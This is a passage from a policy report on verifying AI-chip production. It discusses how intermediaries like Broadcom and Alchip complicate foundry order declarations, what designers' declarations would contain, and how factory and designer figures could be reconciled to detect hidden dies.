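This case illustrates the fourth gap, production split among several plants. SemiAnalysis's figures for Ascend shipments include dies from both TSMC and SMIC, a Chinese foundry that supplies Huawei, but the TSMC dies were in Sophgo's name. Sophgo's declaration would have covered the TSMC dies and Huawei's would have covered the SMIC dies, and neither would have given a regulator a reason to add the two together. The discrepancy would have appeared only if Huawei had also declared its sales, because it would have sold more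 processors than its declared dies could supply.

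## Who counts as the designer when an intermediary places the order

TSMC's records listed Sophgo as the customer for dies that apparently went to Huawei. The name on an order can mislead even when everyone is honest, because many companies hire an intermediary to get their chips made. Google, for example, develops its AI accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with Broadcom, and Broadcom supplies the chips. If an agreement required "the designer" to declare its orders, Google and Broadcom might both report the same chips, or each might leave it to the other.

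### Three ways to order a chip

The simplest arrangement is for a designer to order its own wafers. Large chip companies usually prefer this because it gives them more control over price and quality, according to AnySilicon's trade guide *Understanding TSMC's VCA Program*. Nvidia orders its own wafers for Vera Rubin, and AMD does the same for its Instinct accelerators. No intermediary places these orders, so it's clear who should declare them, though sales further down the chain can get complicated. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a supply agreement for AMD's MI450 systems that could exceed $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), but AMD still orders the wafers directly from the foundry.

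In other cases, a partner does part of the design work, buys the wafers and sells the client finished chips. Broadcom does this for Google's TPU. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed that the two companies signed long-term agreements in April 2026 for Broadcom to develop and supply future TPUs through 2031. Roughly, Google decides what the chip should do, and Broadcom turns that into a layout that TSMC can manufacture, adding some circuits of its own.

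Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. Between May and July 2026, it shipped large numbers of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, to both Google and Anthropic. It also began volume shipments of a newer TPU, the v8i, to Google and started shipping OpenAI's first custom accelerator, Jalapeño. A foundry that sorted its orders by customer could therefore list chips commissioned by six companies under one name, Broadcom.

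MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company best known for phone processors, also works with Google on custom chips, but its role is less clear. The headline of DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026) presents Google and MediaTek as one team and Amazon and Alchip as its rival. This is evidence of a partnership, but it doesn't show which partner buys the wafers, so MediaTek's contract may differ from Broadcom's.

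A design-service firm manages production of a chip that belongs to its client, as Alchip does for Amazon's AI chip, Trainium. Alchip (2026) reports that in May it began shipping a 3-nanometre accelerator to an unnamed North American customer. The customer is almost certainly Amazon, because stock columnist 洪's *過了第三季財報 世芯就進入成長年* dates Alchip's first Trainium3 shipments to late May or June.

The columnist's forecasts also suggest that the wafers pass through Alchip's accounts. The columnist expects Alchip to ship about 1.96 million Trainium3 chips in 2027 for NT$85 billion, or about NT$43,000 each. Alchip's gross margin is forecast to fall to 24 percent, from about 35 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A firm that charged only for engineering would probably have much lower revenue per chip and a higher gross margin. But these estimates come from a stock-advice article, and Alchip's contract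 with Amazon is confidential.

Alchip doesn't handle all of Amazon's production either. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, says Trainium3 is being developed jointly with Alchip and Marvell, an American company that also designs custom chips for cloud providers. 洪 estimates that Alchip is responsible for about 70 percent of Trainium3 wafer starts in 2026 and cites a UBS forecast of about 1.8 million chips for the year. If both figures are right, about 1.26 million chips would go through Alchip and about 540,000 by another route, perhaps through Marvell or directly from Amazon to TSMC.

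Global Unichip (GUC) offers a service similar to Alchip's, from the first specification to finished chips. TSMC is its only foundry, according to TSMC's profile *Global UniChip Corp*, which doesn't name any clients. Chen and Chen's *Alchip, GUC, and Faraday eye 2026 growth on US CSP chip orders* counts GUC among the firms that benefit as American cloud companies design more of their own chips.

Broadcom's business is hard to distinguish from Alchip's. Broadcom contributes more of its own technology, but if Alchip also buys wafers and sells finished chips, the foundry's paperwork will look much the same for both. Clients' roles also change. Amazon has so far only rented out Trainium through its cloud, but it intends to sell the chips to other companies from late 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). DIGITIMES reports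 that Amazon will sell complete racks, as Google does. Amazon would then be both Alchip's client and a chip supplier to other companies.

### Does Anthropic buy its TPUs from Broadcom?

News reports have often described Anthropic as a buyer of Broadcom's TPU systems, and Broadcom's first announcements support this. In December 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, identified Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for racks of Ironwood TPUs, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Channel Dive reported a second order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026.

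By October 2026, however, Anthropic's stock market filing described five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware puts the rent at about $161.2 billion before interest, while an earlier Reuters report, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, gave $125.2 billion. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment from Broadcom and owes it a quarterly fee. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a separate agreement lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of those fees by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash. So "leases" is more accurate than "buys" for most of this capacity.

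Broadcom does not always own the chips either. In June 2026 Compute SPV agreed to buy about one gigawatt of TPU hardware, roughly a million chips, for $35 billion and lease it to Anthropic. None of the companies involved wanted the chips on its own books, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which relies on the Financial Times. The investment firm Apollo set up Compute SPV through its Atlas SP unit, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Atlas put in $800 million of equity and in effect owns Compute SPV. The chips are going to data centres run by Fluidstack, a cloud company, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*.

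Google is the main designer of these million chips, Broadcom supplies them, an Apollo vehicle owns them, Fluidstack houses them and Anthropic uses them. Each company could reasonably describe the chips as its own or as another company's.

In April Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. The Decoder reports that Google sells that hardware to Broadcom, which passes it on to Anthropic. Both descriptions could be true if Broadcom supplies Google with the chips and then buys back complete systems. The same chips would then appear in Broadcom's books as a sale, a purchase and a lease. Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle the question, because it describes the deal only as an agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPU "capacity" (Anthropic, 2026).

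### Whose name TSMC sees

TSMC's Value Chain Alliance (VCA), originally called the Value Chain Aggregator programme, is for design-service firms that bring it customers. Members can supply reusable circuit blocks, do the physical design and arrange wafer production, assembly and testing. The current members are Alchip, GUC, Avnet, imec, ASICLAND, ICC and Toppan. Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell aren't members because they are large enough to deal with TSMC as ordinary customers.

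AnySilicon presents the programme mainly as a service for small companies, which would rather work on their designs than manage a supply chain. Some members can serve customers anywhere, others only in certain countries. Imec, a Belgian research institute, first joined for Europe and later for India. It offers Indian designers mask tape-out and wafer production, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *India gains TSMC foundry service access through imec*. TSMC's tape-out record for an Indian designer's chip could therefore name imec as the customer.

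TSMC's description of the programme doesn't cover whose name goes on the order. If a member buys the wafers and resells them, the contract and invoice would normally be in the member's name. TSMC may still know the client, especially a big one. According to Infobae, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that all makers of advanced chips depend on one supplier and that each company receives an allocation. His chip chief, Peter DeSantis, named TSMC's capacity as one of the main obstacles to selling Trainium. Amazon therefore probably discusses that capacity with TSMC directly instead of leaving it all to Alchip.

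TSMC has less reason to know a start-up that orders a few hundred wafers through an aggregator. Aggregators also sell space on multi-project wafers for prototypes, where several companies' designs may share one wafer so that small customers can split the cost of a mask set. A single order from the aggregator would then cover chips with several owners.

TSMC calls VCA members "independent", but it has owned about 35 percent of GUC for years. Its annual report for 2024 lists GUC among its long-term holdings. That stake matters if an agreement relies on GUC's reports to check TSMC's. Amazon has a much smaller stake in its own intermediary, Alchip. It bought shares in 2024 and 2026 and owns about 1 percent, according to 洪.

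### Two Alchip clients that ran into US controls

Alchip has twice had trouble with US export controls because of a client. The first client was Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, a Chinese company that designs processors. Alchip provided design and production services for Phytium's chips, which TSMC manufactured. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List because it believed they supported China's military. Alchip stopped shipments to Phytium, which had brought in more than a third of Alchip's revenue the year before.

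Phytium made general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators, and it wasn't hiding behind Alchip the way Sophgo may have hidden Huawei. The US government objected to who was using the chips. But the case shows why an order report needs the client's name even when the intermediary is trustworthy. When a government lists a company such as Phytium, a foundry whose records show only Alchip's name can't tell which wafers to stop. It would have to stop all of Alchip's orders or ask Alchip which ones were for Phytium.

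The second client was Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. TrendForce's *Taiwan’s Alchip Adjusts Chip Design for Chinese Automakers to Meet U.S. Standards* (2025) reported in January that an application for Li Auto's driver-assistance chip had failed because of US limits on AI computing power for China. Li Auto had developed the chip, named Schumacher, with Alchip and planned to have TSMC make it on a 5-nanometre process. Tape-out had been due at the end of 2024, but the companies were redesigning the chip. The details are uncertain because TrendForce was relaying a Commercial Times story based on unnamed sources and didn't identify the office that had refused the application.

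A car chip could exceed limits meant for data centres. The same report puts a leading driver-assistance chip at about 800 trillion operations per second, although it doesn't give Schumacher's own figure. If those are 8-bit operations, such a chip's total processing performance is 800 × 8, or 6,400. That exceeds the main US threshold of 4,800, which applies whatever the chip is for.

If the report is accurate, the check worked as intended. It happened before tape-out, and someone had told the authorities the client's name and the chip's performance. A declaration from Alchip that gave only a wafer count would have included neither.

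### Who should have to report?

An agreement could give the duty to declare orders to the company that owns the design, the company that places the order with the foundry, or the company that takes title to the chips, meaning legal ownership. When Nvidia orders its own wafers, it fills all three roles until it sells the chips. If an intermediary places the order, the roles are split between companies.

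| Who must report | Nvidia's Vera Rubin | Google's Ironwood TPU | Amazon's Trainium3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the design | Nvidia | Google, and possibly Broadcom | Amazon |
| Company that orders from the foundry | Nvidia | Broadcom | Alchip for about 70 percent, another company for the rest |
| Company that takes title | Nvidia, then its buyers | Broadcom, then Google, Compute SPV or others | Probably Alchip, then Amazon |

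Treating the owner of the design as the designer works best for a chip that reaches the foundry by several routes. Alchip knows its own share of Trainium3 production, but only Amazon, which owns the design, can be expected to know the total. The owner also knows what the chip is for, which the foundry may not.

The rule is weaker for joint designs. Google and Broadcom could both claim to own part of the TPU and report every chip twice, or each could decide that the other was the owner. The rule could simply require them to name one declarant before tape-out. The owner may also know little about manufacturing. If Google pays Broadcom for finished chips, it has no particular reason to know how many wafers Broadcom started or how many dies failed. A front company like Sophgo can also claim a design as its own, so the rule would not have exposed Huawei.

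If the designer is **the company that orders from the foundry**, its report is easiest to compare with the factory's, because both cover the same wafers under the same contract. For the same reason, the second report adds little, since TSMC already knows what Broadcom and Alchip ordered. If Broadcom and Alchip reported only their own purchases, Google, OpenAI and Amazon would all be missing, and nobody would add Alchip's Trainium3 orders to those placed elsewhere.

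The rule would also have to apply only to orders placed with a foundry. Amazon orders chips from Alchip, which then orders the same chips from TSMC, so a rule covering every purchase order would count them twice.

Counting the company that takes title to the chips as the designer would work badly for following orders. Usually only the foundry has title to unfinished wafers, so the customer's first report would come after production. Title does show who has the right to sell a chip, and the rule looks convenient because companies already track ownership for their accounts.

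A chip could be reported too many times as it changes hands. Broadcom, Google and Compute SPV might each take title to the same TPU, and Broadcom might do so twice if it buys back complete systems. The rule could be limited to the first company to take title from the foundry, but that would usually be the company that placed the order anyway. If the rule covered only the latest owner, Compute SPV would report a million TPUs and Anthropic, which uses them, would report none. The owner could also change again, since Compute SPV would sell the chips to repay its lenders if Anthropic stopped paying rent, according to 董.

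If an agreement can require only one party besides the factories to declare orders, the design owner is the best choice because it can supply information the foundry doesn't have. The intermediary should also report at least which foundry orders belong to which client. Otherwise nobody could match the design owner's total to the foundry's wafers. To make reporting hard to avoid, the agreement could forbid a foundry from starting volume production until the design owner had confirmed the order.

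### How 100,000 chips can turn into 300,000

More reports mean more chances to count the same chips twice. For example, Tom's Hardware describes one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic coming online in 2026 under an agreement with Google Cloud, and CNA describes one gigawatt at Fluidstack's sites from the middle of that year. These figures may overlap or refer to separate capacity. At a million chips per gigawatt, misreading them could make the total too high or too low by up to a million TPUs.

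Suppose a client hires an intermediary to produce 100,000 chips, each with one processor die. The foundry reports making 100,000 good dies, the intermediary reports delivering 100,000 chips, and the client reports receiving them. An office that added the reports would get 300,000. If the client had an annual limit of 150,000, it would appear to have used twice its limit instead of two-thirds of it.

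The reports would probably use different units and arrive months apart, so the mistake would be harder to spot than if the three figures were identical, when most people would notice it. The same 100,000 chips could appear as about 2,605 wafers in the foundry's report, assuming 64 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield, and as about 1,563 racks in the client's report, if each rack holds 64 chips.

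A shared order number would solve this. The foundry would issue the number when it accepted the order, the intermediary would pass it to the client, and all three would include it in their reports:

| Report from | Order number | Quantity reported | Added to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry | F-1001 | 2,605 wafers | 100,000 chips |
| Intermediary | F-1001 | 100,000 chips | 0, because they are the same chips |
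| Client | F-1001 | 1,563 racks | 0, because they are the same chips |

The office would group the reports by order number and count each group once, which gives 100,000. It would use the other two reports to check the first.

A client's contract with an intermediary rarely corresponds to exactly one foundry order. The intermediary might split the 100,000 chips into four orders of 25,000. With a multi-project wafer, one foundry order would include several clients' chips. Each chip design would therefore need its own number, and the intermediary would have to list the foundry orders for each design.

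Trainium3 would also need a common design number. On the estimates for 2026, Alchip would report 1.26 million chips and Amazon would report all 1.8 million, so an office that couldn't match the two reports might record 3.06 million. With the common number, it would see that Alchip's chips were part of Amazon's total and look for the other 540,000 under a different intermediary or in Amazon's own name.

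Shared numbers can also expose missing chips. Suppose the foundry and the intermediary both report 100,000 chips under F-1001, but the client confirms only 60,000. The client might still be waiting for a delivery, some chips might have failed their final test, or the intermediary might have sold the other 40,000 to someone else. The foundry's and intermediary's reports alone would not have revealed such a sale.

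## What a declaration of orders and wafer allocations would contain

Designers already keep most of the records a declaration would need. The table below shows a possible declaration from an invented designer reporting at the end of March. Its accelerator combines two computing dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the figures assume 64 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield, as before. The last column lists the gaps in factory reporting that each field would help to close: whom the order is really for (1), what the die is for (2), where dies go after they leave the foundry (3), designs split among several plants (4), and chips ordered but not yet made (5).

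| Field | Example entry | Company record | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design identifier | D-17, two computing dies per accelerator | Tape-out form, parts list | 1, 4 |
| Foundry and process node | Foundry X, 3-nanometre | Manufacturing contract | 4 |
| Die area | 800 mm² | Layout file | 5 |
| Wafers reserved, by quarter | April–June 6,000; July–September 8,000; October–December 10,000 | Capacity agreement | 5 |
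| Wafers ordered, by quarter | April–June 6,000; July–September 5,000; none after that | Purchase orders and the foundry's acknowledgements | 4, 5 |
| Dies received | 192,000 | Delivery receipts | 3 |
| Packaging plant | Plant P, which used 184,000 dies | Packaging work orders | 3 |
| Memory ordered | 920,000 stacks for April–June | Memory contracts and purchase orders | 2, 5 |
| Finished units | 90,000, after 2,000 failed the final test | Test logs | 2, 4 |
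| Stock | 8,000 dies and 10,000 accelerators | Inventory ledger, warehouse counts | 3 |
| Buyer | 50,000 to a cloud company, 30,000 to a server maker | Invoices, export papers | 1, 3 |

If an intermediary such as Broadcom or Alchip buys the wafers, it will hold many of the records in the middle of the table. The design owner could collect the figures from the intermediary, or the intermediary could report them under the same identifier.

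### Filling in the fields

The design identifier is hard to define because a foundry works from layouts, while an agreement would count products. A designer that uses two foundries has two layouts of the same die. The designer would need one number for the accelerator, another for each layout that goes into it, and a parts list showing how many dies of each kind one accelerator uses. An office with that list could tell which dies go into the same accelerator.

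The useful part of the next field is the complete list of foundries that make the design, since each foundry already knows its own process node. The office needs the die area to convert wafer counts into die counts. A designer would gain little by lying about it, since anyone who buys the chip can open the package and measure the die.

Reserved and ordered wafers need separate fields, and an office should not add the two figures. In the example, the 5,000 wafers ordered for July to September are part of the 8,000 reserved for those months, so adding them would give 13,000, more than the designer has a right to buy. Reserved wafers will often have no design identifier. Nvidia's commitments cover "current and future product architectures", according to the quarterly filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, so some of them are for chips whose design is unfinished. For reserved wafers, the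 form should let a designer give only the foundry and the process node, and add the identifier when it places a firm order.

Many designers never handle a bare die, because the foundry ships wafers straight to the packaging plant. The "dies received" field would therefore have to count dies that anyone receives on the designer's behalf. If the foundry also does the packaging, it hands over no loose dies, and the first figure the designer can confirm is the number of finished packages. The designer should report only one field, the packaging plant, before the goods move. As the Sophgo case suggests, an inspector who knows the destination in advance can check whether the dies arrive.

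The memory order helps show what the dies are for. In the example, 920,000 stacks are enough for 115,000 accelerators, about as many as 6,000 wafers would provide. An office could also compare the order with the memory makers' sales, which is manageable because there are only three large suppliers. But long-term memory contracts may not name a product, so part of this field would be as provisional as the wafer reservations.

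The rules would have to define what counts as a finished unit. One package with two computing dies could count as one chip or two, and counting it as two would double the total. The designer should also report each product's performance and memory, because the same die may go into both a graphics card and a data-centre accelerator.

The stock field should cover loose dies as well as finished accelerators, and give the location of both. In the example, 184,000 of the 192,000 dies received went into packages and 8,000 remain. Those 184,000 dies made 92,000 packages, of which 90,000 passed the final test. The designer sold 80,000 of these and kept 10,000. Without the stock figures, the office could not account for the 8,000 dies and 10,000 accelerators that were not sold, and would not know whether anything was wrong.

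The designer can name its direct buyer with confidence, but it may have to rely on the server maker for the name of the final user. The form should mark that answer as second-hand.

### Why an allocation is weaker evidence than a delivery

An inspector can count delivered dies, but a wafer allocation depends on the designer's sales forecast, which can be badly wrong. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" from China that quarter, according to a summary republished by Climateer Invest (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Forecasts can also rise, as when Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months.

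Shortages give customers a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a foundry can make 10,000 wafers and two designers each need 8,000. If the foundry divides its output in proportion to their requests, each gets 5,000. If one asks for 16,000, it gets about 6,700 and its rival gets about 3,300. The rival can regain its share by asking for 16,000 too. Each designer then gets 5,000 again, but their combined requests have risen from 16,000 wafers to 32,000, although neither needs more wafers.

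It is unclear how common exaggerated orders are for AI chips. The conditions for them exist, since Kress says demand for Nvidia's products exceeds supply, and Nvidia expects memory to stay scarce until the end of fiscal 2028, according to CIO Dive (2026). Contracts can discourage exaggeration by making the designer pay in advance or pay for capacity it doesn't use. A declaration should therefore include how much of each reservation the designer has prepaid and what it would owe if it cancelled.

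Under an agreement that limits chip production, a designer close to its annual limit would have a reason to understate its plans to the monitoring office while exaggerating them to the foundry. Comparing its declaration with the foundry's records would expose the discrepancy, provided both companies described the same reservation.

Allocations are still worth collecting because they provide months of warning. In the example, the designer made 90,000 accelerators by the end of March and has reserved 24,000 wafers for the rest of the year, enough for about 460,000 more. If its annual limit were 400,000, the office would learn in April that the designer was on course for about 550,000. If wafers take four months to process, those due from October would not start until June, so the office would have time to ask the designer to cut its reservation.

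Despite the warning, the designer might cancel the last 10,000 wafers and stay within the limit. An office could judge how reliable each company's reservations are by comparing them with its later deliveries. If a designer usually takes delivery of 70 percent of what it reserves, applying that rate would reduce the 460,000 accelerators to about 320,000, and its total for the year to a little over 410,000. But only deliveries should count towards the limit, because otherwise a designer could break an agreement by making a bad forecast.

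### What Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom already publish

Public companies already tell investors something about their future orders. Nvidia publishes the most useful figures, which have grown quickly. The table combines figures from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Boardroom Alpha, Tom's Hardware and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Supply and capacity commitments | Data-centre revenue in the quarter |
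| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $51.2 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion | $75.2 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion | $89.0 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion | $107.6 billion |

Nvidia's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while its data-centre revenue roughly doubled. Nvidia is now signing longer contracts. In October 2025 nearly all of the commitments were due by the end of fiscal 2027, but a year later $321 billion of the $390 billion was due after that date. Nvidia also attributes most of the increase in each of the last two quarters to memory, so the eightfold growth does not mean that it ordered eight times as many chips.

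Nvidia provides enough information for a rough estimate of how many chips the total would cover. It equates 1.5 million GPUs (graphics processing units, its name for its accelerators) at a planned Ohio data-centre campus with $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including networking and other equipment. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so making the goods costs about a quarter of the revenue, or $25,000 to $33,000 per GPU. At that cost, $390 billion would pay for between 11.7 million and 15.6 million GPUs.

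But that calculation assumes that the commitments cover everything in the system. If the whole $390 billion were for memory, and memory made up a third of the cost, it would be enough for 35 million to 47 million GPUs. Neither assumption is realistic. The true number is somewhere between the two results, but the total doesn't show where. Some of the components will also go into products other than AI accelerators. Higher component prices could also make the commitment larger for the same number of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher costs to honour existing customer orders, and expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter.

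Nvidia's figures on inventory and buyers have similar limits. Its inventory was worth $31.6 billion in July 2026, up from $25.8 billion in April, as it prepared to introduce Vera Rubin. That total includes raw materials and partly finished goods as well as chips ready to sell. For October 2025, Game Industry Library (2025) lists four unnamed direct customers that accounted for 22, 17, 14 and 12 percent of the money buyers owed Nvidia. Investors can see from this that a few customers matter a great deal, but a monitoring office would need their names.

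Nvidia sometimes discloses how many chips a customer will deploy. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), it announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy another 2 million GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in mid-2028. The announcement gives the buyer, the quantity and the period, which is more than an office could get from the $390 billion, but it lacks the chip design and the quarterly schedule. It was also voluntary, so a less welcome deal might never become public.

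AMD and Broadcom also report purchase commitments in dollars in their annual reports, but their totals are not directly comparable with Nvidia's. AMD's total has included software and technology licences as well as wafers and substrates, while Broadcom's has left out orders the company can cancel without penalty. The public figures for Broadcom's largest deals are often in gigawatts, such as the 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic. Gigawatts are closer to a chip count than dollars are, but converting them requires knowing the power consumption of chips that may not exist yet.

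### What the US government asked both sides in 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) is an early example of a government asking chip makers and their customers about the same shortage. The Bureau published it in September and gave companies until 8 November to reply. It asked American and foreign designers, foundries, packaging companies, distributors and buyers to respond, and provided a standard form so that it could compare the answers. One aim was to find "potential inconsistent demand signals", which exaggerated orders would produce.

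The Bureau asked designers and manufacturers which process nodes they could provide and which products had the largest backlogs. For each of those products, it asked for the past month's sales, where the product was fabricated and packaged, and the top three customers with their shares of sales. It also asked companies how much stock they held, how they divided scarce supply among customers, and for their book-to-bill ratio. This is the ratio of new orders to goods shipped and billed, so a figure well above 1 means that orders are arriving much faster than the company is filling them.

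The Bureau required buyers to estimate how much they would purchase over the next six months if there were no production constraints, and how much they actually expected to get. An agreement on AI chips should require both estimates too. If a designer wants 16,000 wafers but expects 5,000, reporting both numbers gives the office a much better forecast than reporting only the 16,000. The Bureau also asked buyers about the usual length of their purchase commitments and about "decommits", its term for notices that a supplier will not deliver what it promised on time.

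The form would have needed changes to work as a declaration. It measured stock in days of supply, which an office can't convert into a number of chips without knowing how fast the company uses them. It covered only three customers per product, so a small front company would probably have escaped notice. It also had no common order number to connect a foundry's answers with a designer's.

The larger problem was that the request was voluntary, so companies could decide what to leave out. The Bureau offered to keep business secrets out of the public file, but TSMC said its reply would contain no data on specific customers. Without that data, the Bureau could study the shortage in general but could not compare TSMC's account of an order with the designer's.

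### What exporters of H200s have to certify

The Bureau took a different approach in January 2026, when it made designers' supply plans a condition of selling to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips exported from the United States to China and Macau, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips, but it now considers applications case by case if the applicant provides a set of certifications.

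The company applying for the licence signs the certifications. That could be the designer or another exporter, but it is not the foundry. Among other things, it must certify that:

- the exports will not delay any order from a US customer for any of the applicant's own advanced chips;
- production for China will not divert global foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users.

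The applicant also reports how many units it has shipped to US customers. Exports can't exceed 50 percent of that amount. The Bureau's introduction states the cap in terms of product shipped, while the rule itself uses total processing performance. The two measures are equivalent for a single model whose specifications have not changed.

The applicant has to provide "necessary supporting data" for its claims about supply, but the rule does not list which documents would be enough. The Bureau promises to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate". An independent laboratory has to test a sample of the chips before export, but it confirms only their technical capabilities. The foundry does not have to confirm the claim about its capacity.

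A designer may be unable to tell whether that claim is true. Suppose Nvidia buys 2,000 extra wafers for H200s and keeps all its US production as planned. Its own records would show no diversion. But if AMD had wanted the same 2,000 wafers for an American customer, Nvidia's order did take capacity from a US user. TSMC would know about AMD's request, but Nvidia would not. The Bureau could check the certification properly only if it had the foundry's figures or declarations from every large designer.

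John Moolenaar welcomed the certification but doubted that applicants could meet it. In a January letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), he noted that the H200 uses HBM3E, the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all expected the wider memory shortage to last through 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, and Nvidia was thought to have about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to build the other 1.3 million or so with memory that American customers also wanted.

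An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288, so 1.3 million H200s would use about as much as 640,000 of the newer chips. The rule doesn't mention memory supply, and the promise not to delay US orders covers it only indirectly, and only for the applicant's own customers. If Nvidia's H200s used memory that AMD needed for an American buyer, Nvidia could still truthfully sign that promise. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on how HBM3E availability would affect its licensing decisions. A declaration with a memory field would have given the department some of the figures it needed to answer.

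The reported orders were also a poor guide to deliveries, at least by the summer. The 50 percent cap alone would have prevented Nvidia from filling them unless US customers had received at least 4 million H200s. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia earned less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, from shipments to China of data-centre products in the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 36,000 chips. An office that saw only the orders could not have told whether Nvidia had built the rest and was storing them, had used the memory for other products, or had never started making them. It would also have needed the finished-unit and stock fields.

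## How the designer's figures would be checked against the factory's

For each order, the foundry would report how many wafers it finished and how many working dies it shipped, and the designer would report how many dies it received and what it did with them. An office comparing the two reports would have to convert wafers into chips and allow for the months in between. Each adjustment is an opportunity to hide a real shortfall.

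### From wafers to working dies

The office would first group the reports by order number, which would also keep it from counting the same chips twice. If only one company has reported an order, the other may be late or may have written down the wrong order number, and the office should find out which.

It would then convert wafers into gross dies, meaning all whole dies, good or bad. The formula is the same as before, πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S), where *d* is the wafer's diameter, *S* is the die's area and √(2S) is the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the unrounded result is 64.8. Rounding down gives 64 dies and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 65, a difference of 10,000 dies on an order of 10,000 wafers.

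The edge of the wafer matters more. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip production, assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, which reduces *d* to 294 mm and the result to about 62. An online calculator from TechInsights also has inputs for the width of the "streets" where the saw cuts and the space taken up by test sites. The formula also assumes a square die, but the machines that print these chips can expose at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, so an 800 mm² die has to be oblong. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compared several versions of the formula with exact counts for dies of different sizes and proportions, and gave coefficients that make them accurate enough to use.

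Once a chip is in production, the office doesn't need a formula, because the foundry knows exactly how many dies its masks print on a wafer. For the same reason, AnySilicon advises chip companies to get the final number from the foundry. The foundry could declare that number once for each design, and an inspector could check it by looking at one wafer. The formula would still help the office notice a declared number that is badly wrong.

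Yield is much harder to check from outside. Epoch AI uses a typical range of 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies. If 10,000 wafers hold 650,000 dies, between 325,000 and 552,500 of them might work. The office would have to rely on the factory's test results, the designer's count, or both.

### How 32,500 dies could disappear

Suppose a foundry finishes 10,000 wafers with 65 dies each, or 650,000 dies. The true yield is 70 percent, so 455,000 of them work, but the foundry reports a yield of 65 percent, or 422,500 working dies. The 32,500 working dies it leaves out are enough for 16,250 two-die accelerators. An outsider would have no reason to find a 65 percent yield suspicious.

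Whether the designer's declaration exposes this depends on who received the dies and on whether the designer is honest:

| What happened | Foundry reports shipping | Designer reports receiving | Visible gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 455,000 went to an honest designer | 422,500 | 455,000 | 32,500 |
| All 455,000 went to a designer that repeats the false yield | 422,500 | 422,500 | None |
| 422,500 went to an honest designer and 32,500 to another buyer | 422,500 | 422,500 | None |

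If a factory understates its yield, an honest designer that received all the dies would expose the false report immediately, because the designer's count would be higher than the factory's and losses in shipping could only make it lower. If the designer repeats the false yield, the two declarations will match, but both companies have to lie.

The last case is more worrying, because the designer tells the truth and its declaration still supports the foundry's false one. How easily this could happen depends on the contract. A designer that buys whole wafers receives both good and bad dies, and its own tests would show a yield of 70 percent. If the foundry sells tested dies or does the packaging itself, the designer may never see the rejects and has to rely on the foundry's count of them.

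Counting the rejects would help in both cases where the declarations match. At a yield of 65 percent there should be 227,500 bad dies, but the foundry has only 195,000. If the agreement required plants to keep rejected dies until the office had finished its comparison, an inspector could count or weigh them and find that 32,500 were missing. The plant might replace the missing dies with scrap from another order, so the inspector would also have to examine a sample.

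The office could also compare yields for different products made on the same process. A textbook formula in the University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)* is

yield = 1/(1 + DS)ⁿ,

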